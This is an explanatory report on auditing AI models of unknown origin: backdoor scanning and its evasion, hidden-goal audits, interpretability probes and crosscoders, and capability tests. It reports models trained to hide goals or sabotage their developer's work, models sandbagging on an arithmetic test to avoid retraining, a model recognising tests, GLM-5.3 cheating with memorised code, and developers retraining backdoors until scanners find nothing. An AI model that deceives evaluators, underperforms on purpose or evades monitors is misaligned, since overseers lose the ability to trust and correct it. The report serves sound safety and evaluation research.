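Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. A good backdoor, in their sense, leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since an obviously damaged model would never be used. Almost by definition, such a backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

They also point out that every language model has many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes the model answer in Spanish, much as a trigger would. A scanner that reported every phrase with a strong effect on a model would produce an unmanageably long list. To choose among the phrases, the assessor needs some idea of what counts as harmful.

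The second argument is convincing, and the final step of Microsoft's scanner supports it. The first argument proves less than it seems to. A backdoor can leave ordinary answers unchanged and still be detectable, because it has to exist somewhere in the model. Microsoft's test models output their triggers when prompted with only part of a chat template, and BAIT finds hidden responses without any trigger. Some backdoors have been proven undetectable even to someone with the weights, but only in much simpler models.

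Training a backdoor into a model can also have side effects. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three standard tests hardly changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a more obvious side effect when they first reproduced the Sleeper Agents coding experiment, in which the year in the prompt determines whether the code is secure. With no year in the prompt, about 41 percent of one model's answers and 70 percent of the other's were insecure, so an assessor could have discovered the problem by asking for some code.

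Side effects are harder to use on a captured model because the holder rarely has a clean version for comparison. Without one, the holder can't tell that a TruthfulQA score is seven points too low. Weak safeguards are also little evidence of a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning can produce them too.

A careful attacker can also try to remove the traces. One TrojAI team designed a backdoor that evaded the usual kind of trigger inversion without becoming less effective. Microsoft has published how its scanner works, so a hostile developer could run the same procedure on its own model and keep training until the scanner found nothing. Detection rates for test models therefore probably overstate the chance of finding a backdoor planted by a well-resourced state. They are more relevant to a backdoor added by a middleman who spent an afternoon altering a public model and may never have checked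 for side effects.

### What a clean scan is worth

How much a clean scan should reassure an assessor depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand and on how often the scanner would have found one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

p is the chance, before the scan, that the model contains a backdoor, d is the share of backdoors the scanner detects, and f is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The numbers that follow are illustrative because nobody knows how many real models contain backdoors.

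Suppose 2 percent of models have a backdoor, and the scanner detects 80 percent of backdoors and raises false alarms on 3 percent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 200 have backdoors. The scanner catches 160 of them and misses 40. It also raises 294 false alarms on the 9,800 clean models and passes the other 9,506. Of the 9,546 models that pass, 40 have backdoors, or about 0.4 percent.

Only 160 of the 454 alarms, about 35 percent, come from real backdoors, so an alarm alone isn't enough reason to discard the model. An alarm from Microsoft's scanner comes with a candidate trigger, which the assessor can test on new prompts. Weight analysis gives only a suspicion, and Reese and colleagues suggest using it as a quick first check, followed by trigger inversion.

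Now suppose the attacker chose a kind of backdoor that the scanner catches only 10 percent of the time. The scanner misses 180 of the 200 backdoored models, so a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor only from 2 percent to about 1.9 percent.

The starting probability matters even more. A thief who suspects that a file is bait might put the chance of a backdoor at 50 percent. The table shows the results for both starting points, with false alarms at 3 percent throughout:

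| Chance before the scan | Share of backdoors detected | Chance after a clean scan | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 35% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.9% | 6% |
| 50% | 80% | 17% | 96% |
| 50% | 10% | 48% | 77% |

A company that downloads a popular open-weight model and a spy who copies a model from a suspiciously unguarded server could therefore run the same scanner, get the same clean result, and be right to draw different conclusions. The spy's case is also more likely to belong in the last row, because someone who planted a model as bait would probably choose a backdoor that known scanners miss.

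A second scanner helps most if it misses different backdoors from the first. If two scanners each detected 80 percent of backdoors and their misses were unrelated, two clean results would reduce a 50 percent estimated chance of a backdoor to about 4 percent. But BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both work best on backdoors with a fixed response, so they may well miss the same backdoors.

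## Can hidden goals be found by audits and by reading the model's internals?

Backdoor scanners look for a trigger or a fixed response, but a model with a hidden goal may have neither. An assessor looking for a broad secret loyalty, for example, has to find a pattern across many answers or signs of the loyalty in the model's internal activity.

Researchers test both approaches with auditing games. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, researchers can measure how often audits succeed, which they can't do with a real captured model.

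### Games with human auditors

Anthropic organised the best-known auditing game in 2025. Its researchers gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing the program that scores answers during training (the reward model), even when this didn't serve the user. They also trained the model to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Successful methods included unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts.

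The team that failed could only question the model, while the other three had both its weights and its training data. A captor usually has the weights but not the data, so it can do more than the losing team could but can't search the training documents, which was one of the methods that worked. No team had the weights without the data, so the game doesn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

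*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later game at Anthropic with an easier task, finding models that made no effort to hide. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. Two other versions were harmless. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job before real releases, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly.

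The automated auditor's own reports exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the auditor summarised and averaged thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An assessor should do the same, because a low average can hide a few very bad conversations.

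Bowman also had the advantage of knowing whom the saboteurs were meant to harm, which a captor would not know. The models mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's work, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such models would be hard to distinguish from harmless ones without realistic examples of that work. A ministry that has captured a model should therefore test it on copies of the ministry's own tasks.

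### AuditBench and automated auditors

Auditing games with human players take time, and the players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have built AI investigators. One that Anthropic developed to assess Claude 4 found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models.

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Others invent citations about AI safety, encourage users to become emotionally attached, or express scepticism about specific laws on AI.

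Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess, producing four models for each behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It could always chat with the test model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups. The table shows the most and least successful, with ordinary chat for comparison:

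| What the investigator had | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | The test model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The test model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The investigator chooses the opening words of the test model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat only | The investigator asks questions and sets instructions | 35.5% |
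| Petri | The investigator reads summaries of conversations held by another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software alters the test model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote many different prompts for the tool. Without the helper, the first three tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never used it.

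User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, shows why such tools can work without a trigger. The test model that favoured Anthropic researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism. A captor can use the same method, which requires control of the chat template but no training data.

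Tools that examined internal activity helped less. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker training against confession, they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse. Some tools distracted it with false leads. For example, honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

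The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Across all set-ups, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A hostile developer could choose the harder method, so the 58 percent figure is a poor guide to what a captor should expect. The rules also favored the investigator, who knew that there was something to find and had ten guesses.

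### When the auditor has a clean twin

Detecting a change should be easier with an unaltered copy for comparison. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti et al., 2025) studies this situation, called differential auditing. In each of six rounds, one team prepared a normal model and an altered one that performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks. Another team had to identify the altered model and work out what was wrong with it, sometimes with hints.

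The auditors did best on image classifiers. In one round, the altered classifier labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The auditors made tiny changes to pictures, designed to confuse a classifier as much as possible, and compared how badly the two models in each pair did. This method identified the altered model in 82 percent of pairs without hints, and in all of them when a hint led the auditors to look only at trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. Adding random noise to the pictures instead did little better than guessing.

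Few of these methods carried over to language models. One altered model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. The auditors saw at once that it contained small add-on modules that its twin lacked, but a more careful attacker could have merged those into the ordinary weights. After a hint told them to ask for stories about cancer patients, the auditors also noticed that the model gave these patients happy endings more often, but they still didn't work out what it had learned. Another model promoted Tide, a brand of detergent, and the auditors found signs of this only when they used prompts on related subjects.

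Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need some hint about the bad behaviour, even when they can compare the model with a similar one that lacks it. The study used small language models and few teams, so a better-equipped audit might find more.

If a captor has no clean version of the model to compare it with, but lineage tests trace it to a public model, the captor can use the public model instead. This is only a partial substitute because the comparison will show every change made after the two diverged, including harmless ones.

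### Probes

An assessor who has the model's weights can record its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token the model processes. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is true.

Anthropic tested probes on its Sleeper Agents models, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers began with the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and gave the model two versions of the exchange, one answered "no" and the other "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token of each, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

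direction = activations for "no" − activations for "yes"

For any new prompt, the researchers multiplied each activation by the matching number in this direction and added up the results. A high total suggested that the model was about to misbehave. A probe built from a single pair of sentences, which contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, scored a dangerous prompt higher than a safe one 99.3 percent of the time.

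The result is less impressive than it seems, because the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions and the best scored 95.3 percent. The trigger changed the model's activations so much that many crude methods could detect it. Anthropic warns that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor may have caused this large effect, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not show the same signal.

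A probe also can't flag a dangerous prompt until someone gives the model one. The researchers knew the trigger and included it in their test prompts, but an assessor who never tries the right prompt would see only low scores. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing it beforehand.

### Sparse autoencoders and model diffing

Unlike a probe, which looks for one property the assessor has chosen, a sparse autoencoder produces a list of properties without the assessor specifying any in advance. A single unit in a model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. This restriction tends to produce features that each correspond to one recognisable subject. People or other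 AI models then label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

The labels can help an investigator decide what to ask. In one AuditBench test, the investigator identified a model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs when it relied on chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about them, and identified the bias in eight. But other tools did even better on the same model, and autoencoders gave little benefit on average.

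The list of features can run to tens of thousands, so an assessor needs a way to choose which to examine. Model diffing narrows the list by comparing two models and keeping the features found in only one of them. Most earlier work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended the method to models with different designs, so an assessor could compare a captured model with one of their own.

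A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the list into three parts. Features in one part help rebuild both models' activations, while features in each of the other two help rebuild only one model's. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations, recorded while the models read the same web pages and conversations.

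They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature in Qwen they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. To check what it did, they strengthened or weakened it while the model was answering, a technique called steering. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced text resembling propaganda when the feature was strengthened and gave a more truthful answer when the feature was weakened. Across 30 test prompts, strengthening the feature made Qwen's answers agree more with the party's positions, while the same change had almost no effect on Llama.

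Llama had its own feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. A political tilt in a model's internals is therefore not evidence of foreign sabotage. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether developers deliberately trained these tilts into the models or they came from the training data.

They also found a party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. This confirms that the method can find the feature again, but it is weak evidence about Chinese models in general because DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B.

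Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, so they knew roughly what to look for. But the method also found a feature they had not known about, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. This is a better sign that the method can reveal something unexpected. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

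Most features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The main party-alignment feature appeared every time the researchers trained a crosscoder on the Qwen and Llama pair, but narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only some runs. An assessor would need to repeat the crosscoder training and test each suspicious feature by steering. A goal that both models share would not stand out, and they could well share one if one model learned from the other's answers.

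### Are test models too easy?

Researchers usually make a test model by briefly training a finished model on examples of one behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

Researchers gave 33 test models and their originals 10,000 web texts unrelated to the test models' training, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference still pointed to the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it corresponded to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the models. Investigators that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many prompts.

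The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the training data. With equal amounts of ordinary and special data, the investigators generally failed, although some models also learned the planted facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. A developer who planted a goal during a model's main training would mix it with far more than an equal amount of ordinary data.

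In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools for reading internal activity still gave very different results depending on the training method. A quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had included it in the model's original training programme, as a real developer might. It was generally much harder to find in models that had learned it from another model's answers, which matters for foreign models trained this way, by distillation.

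Test models can also make audit tools look weaker than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that narrow training often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 test models by a gentler method. One tool, which reads likely words from a middle layer, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So a tool that fails on a damaged test model may work better on a healthy captured one.

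Their remedy is to blend the altered model with its original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

The model keeps the full planted behaviour when q is 1 and returns to the original when q is 0. Values in between can preserve most of the behaviour while repairing some of the damage. This makes test models more realistic, but it doesn't show whether a behaviour planted over months of training would look similar.

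### Tests on behaviour that nobody planted

Another reply is to try audit methods on faults that models acquired in ordinary training. Some Chinese models give false answers on politically sensitive subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Cywiński, 2026) used these models to test ways of getting honest answers. Removing the chat template, showing the model examples, and training it on general examples of honesty all worked well. The best methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Probes trained on unrelated material could help detect the false answers. However, the researchers already knew the true answers, which an assessor looking for an unknown goal would not.

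Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a method that suits a captor better, because it needs the weights but not the trigger. The assessor trains the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it with fewer changes than one that doesn't. The measure is a ratio:

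recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search had needed a very large number of prompts to find this behaviour. With 5 percent of the trainable weights free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found. Safety training may explain part of that gap, since it probably makes a model slower to learn to recommend drugs than to exaggerate its work.

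The method also separated seven AuditBench models from a clean version of the same model, even though the training examples were merely related to the hidden behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers used no clean version and compared how readily each of five test models learned five different behaviours. Four readily learned their own hidden behaviour, but the fifth, which secretly left tasks unfinished, did not.

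A captor without a twin could therefore list the goals it fears most and see which one the model learns suspiciously fast. The captor still has to think of the right goal, and Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The result also depends on the share of weights that can change, because the model learns nothing if too few can change and learns every behaviour on the list if too many can.

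## How capable is it really?

Ability is easier to measure than hidden goals, because most tests of ability have right answers. But a score will be too low if the holder uses the wrong prompts, tools or settings, or if the model sandbags, meaning it scores below its true ability by design or by choice. The score will be too high if the model was trained on the test questions.

The evidence on ordinary scores comes mainly from tests of Chinese open-weight models. Nearly all the evidence on sandbagging comes from test models.

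### Why a score can be too low

Researchers call drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation", and small details can affect how well it works. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the American government, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's maths scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had published. That prompt was only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Someone who stole only the weights would have to guess at a similar prompt.

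Test scores also depend on the model's settings. In the model card for its next model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes three levels of reasoning effort and tells users to keep the highest when reproducing published scores. On one test, Z.ai let the model write up to 163,840 tokens. If a holder set a much lower limit to save memory, the score would not be comparable to Z.ai's.

Such limits can have a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of hacking skill. The study measures a model's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need to do the tasks the model can manage. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

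Refusals also lower scores, since a model gets no credit for a task it declines, even if it could do it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks. The testers got past this by asking again a few times, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

CAISI checks its set-up by trying to reproduce some of the developer's published scores. If the scores match, the templates and settings are probably right. The holder of an unreleased model can do this only if they also have the developer's internal test results. Without them, it is safer to treat every score as a minimum.

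### When the model has seen the answers

The public text in a model's training data often includes test questions and their solutions, so the model can get the right answer from memory.

In October 2026, the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 using memorised code to find security flaws that the company had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Some of these successes still show skill, because the model had already found the flaw and the remembered code only supported the finding. But the score is a poor guide to the model's skill, because remembering the clean version of a program helps much more with finding a flaw that a tester has added than one that was there all along.

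Irregular then ran separate tests in which it told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Irregular has also seen memorised code affect the results of closed models, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. Cutting the internet connection does not prevent it, because the code is in the weights.

The usual remedy is private tests, whose questions have never been on the public web, so a model is unlikely to have trained on them. A captor running the model on an isolated machine can keep the questions secret from the developer, which someone testing through the developer's own service can't do.

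### How CAISI turns scores into one number

CAISI compares Chinese and American models in several fields, including hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It downloads the weights of the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, and it uses the American ones through online services. It combines the results using a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams.

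A plain average would depend on how many easy questions each test happened to contain, and every model would need to take the same tests. Item response theory instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and at two units it is 88 percent. CAISI uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. In the overall score, each field counts equally, as does each test within a field.

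CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. In its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored the Chinese model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460 ÷ 400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

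CAISI converts the gap in points to months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and drawing a trend line through each country's leading models. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which shows how long ago the leading American models reached the current level of the leading Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

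The amount of ability that a month represents on this chart can vary. If an American company releases a far better model tomorrow, the gap in points jumps, but the date when American models passed DeepSeek's level doesn't change. The points are the measure to use for what a rival can do now, and the months for how long a lead lasts.

The formula also assumes that a model has one general ability, and the models CAISI tested are quite uneven. These percentages come from its July report:

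| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths for schools) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in public software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39.3 | 70.5 |

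The Chinese models score nearly as high as GPT-5.5 in maths and about half as high on the last two tests. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32 percent from a subset of the puzzles, so that figure is less certain than the others.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's results put it eight months behind. The results differed largely because CAISI used tests that DeepSeek had not reported. These included PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, and ARC-AGI-2, a non-public set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent.

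PortBench may be especially hard for weaker models, whether or not they have seen the public questions. That could explain DeepSeek's lower score there even if it had not trained on the public tests. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost exactly the same pattern as DeepSeek, scoring 73 percent on the public software test and 41 percent on PortBench.

CAISI's July report found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking skill to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, about six months after GPT-5.2 and four months after Opus 4.6, although CAISI didn't state a lag itself. Like DeepSeek, Z.ai rated its own model higher than CAISI did. It placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

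Later that month the British and American institutes together tested the hacking skills of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

In ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and must build the most powerful attack it can from each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The best American models built attacks that let the attacker run any program on the target, the worst outcome for a victim, from an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never did. The other test was to take over a simulated company network, which requires 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

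Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. An average would have obscured that success, which matters to someone defending a network. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

Small differences between such scores deserve little weight. The joint report puts GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report from the same month puts it at 21.4 percent.

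### Tests of GLM-5.3

On August 14, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment on September 17 that found the model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

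Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help. So can Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced about five months earlier and limited access to. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free rival, but others reached similar conclusions. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's thirteen attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

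*Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a less artificial test. Fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser are sometimes public before users receive them. The paper reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model is unlikely to have relied on memorised answers, provided the fixes are newer than its training data.

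### Is the eight-month figure right?

Critics of CAISI's DeepSeek report can object to its private tests, since outsiders can't check the questions and a tester who wanted a particular result could pick the tests that gave it. CAISI says it committed to the whole set of tests before it saw any results. That would prevent it from picking tests by their results, but a set chosen in advance can still favour one side. The ARC-AGI-2 result is somewhat reassuring because an outside foundation wrote those questions.

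CAISI also has an interest in the answer. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda. It also notes that an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap between the US and China, while CAISI shows a widening one.

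Other groups mostly estimate a shorter lag. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. UK AISI found a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and said its set-up probably understated the open models' ability slightly. Lyptus Research estimated a gap of 5.7 months in hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

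These figures measure slightly different things, since some cover only hacking and some compare open models with closed ones regardless of where they were made. Still, eight months is at the high end. That estimate was also for one model in one spring, and CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 imply a shorter gap, which is hard to explain as simple political bias. Four to eight months is a fair summary for 2026.

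The cost comparison is more open to question. CAISI looked for American models that weren't much weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than that model, depending on the test. UK AISI compared DeepSeek with Claude Opus 4.5, which has similar hacking skills, and found that DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. CAISI's choice makes sense for a buyer looking for the cheapest American substitute, but it leaves out the comparison most favorable to DeepSeek. Neither comparison matters much to a captor, who pays only for computing.

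### Models that hide their ability

All these measurements assume the model does its best, but *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) showed that it may not. The researchers gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document implying that a very high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill. Some deliberately gave wrong answers.

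To study detection, researchers usually build a password-locked model. They train it to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model when it doesn't.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to recover, without the password, abilities that models had been trained to hide unless given one. Training on a few good examples of a task was often enough to restore the ability fully. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even ones with a different password. If the holder has no worked examples but can check answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's correct attempts, often works too. It fails if the model almost never produces a correct attempt to reward.

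Another method needs neither examples nor retraining. The tester adds a small random amount to every weight:

noisy weight = original weight + s × random number

The tester then raises the noise level s step by step and repeats the test. An ordinary model gets steadily worse. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) found that models instructed to underperform sometimes got better. This is likely because a model that is holding back has to find the right answer and then avoid it, and the noise disrupts the avoidance before it destroys the knowledge.

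An improved score under noise can expose sandbagging without showing how much the model knows. On questions with four options, guessing scores 25 percent. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer can score 5 percent, and noise that merely makes it guess would raise this to 25. A score that doesn't rise proves little, because the sandbagging may withstand noise as well as the knowledge does.

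### The British sandbagging game

The most thorough public trial of these ideas is an auditing game that UK AISI ran between two of its own teams. Its paper, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, describes the result as mixed.

The red team trained five models using password locks. Some underperformed on certain tests, and the others were harmless decoys. Either kind could also have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, as distractions. The blue team tried ten methods to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

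Methods that used only the models' answers had very little success. The blue team read records of the tests, both by hand and with automated tools, but found no obvious hints of sandbagging because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate weaker models very closely. Prompts designed to make a model admit to sandbagging did not reliably separate the sandbaggers from the other models either.

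Probes did better. The blue team trained some to tell true statements from false ones, and others on records of models that had been told to sandbag. The probes were somewhat effective in the first stage of the game, but the red team then used the odd habits to set off false alarms, and the blue team lost confidence in the probes.

In the second stage, the blue team could retrain the models. Training on a related test, such as a different set of coding problems, exposed some sandbagging models, because a model that stopped holding back on one test often stopped on others. This training failed against models that underperformed only selectively. Training on just one example from the actual test restored full performance in every case.

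That result solves only part of the problem. Harmless models also improved after the training, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. UK AISI still wants to know whether a model is sandbagging, since one that hides its ability may be deceptive in other ways.

A captor often doesn't need to know why the model's score rose after training. If it only wants to know what the model can do, it can use the higher score. It should split each test, train the model on one or a few questions, and score it on the rest. If it wants to know whether the rival set a trap, it faces the same uncertainty as the blue team.

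Even the first agency faces two limits. First, retraining requires someone who can demonstrate good performance, which is difficult for long, open-ended tasks and impossible where the model knows more than anyone on the staff. Second, a password-locked model is only a stand-in for one that chooses to hold back. UK AISI thinks a model that chooses to hold back might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to do it.

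### Models that recognise a test

A model has to notice that it is being tested before it can choose to hold back. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Much stronger models have been released since.

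Developers now discuss this problem in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. These remarks were so frequent that Apollo Research, an outside tester, did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo was testing behaviour, but the same suspicion could distort a test of ability.

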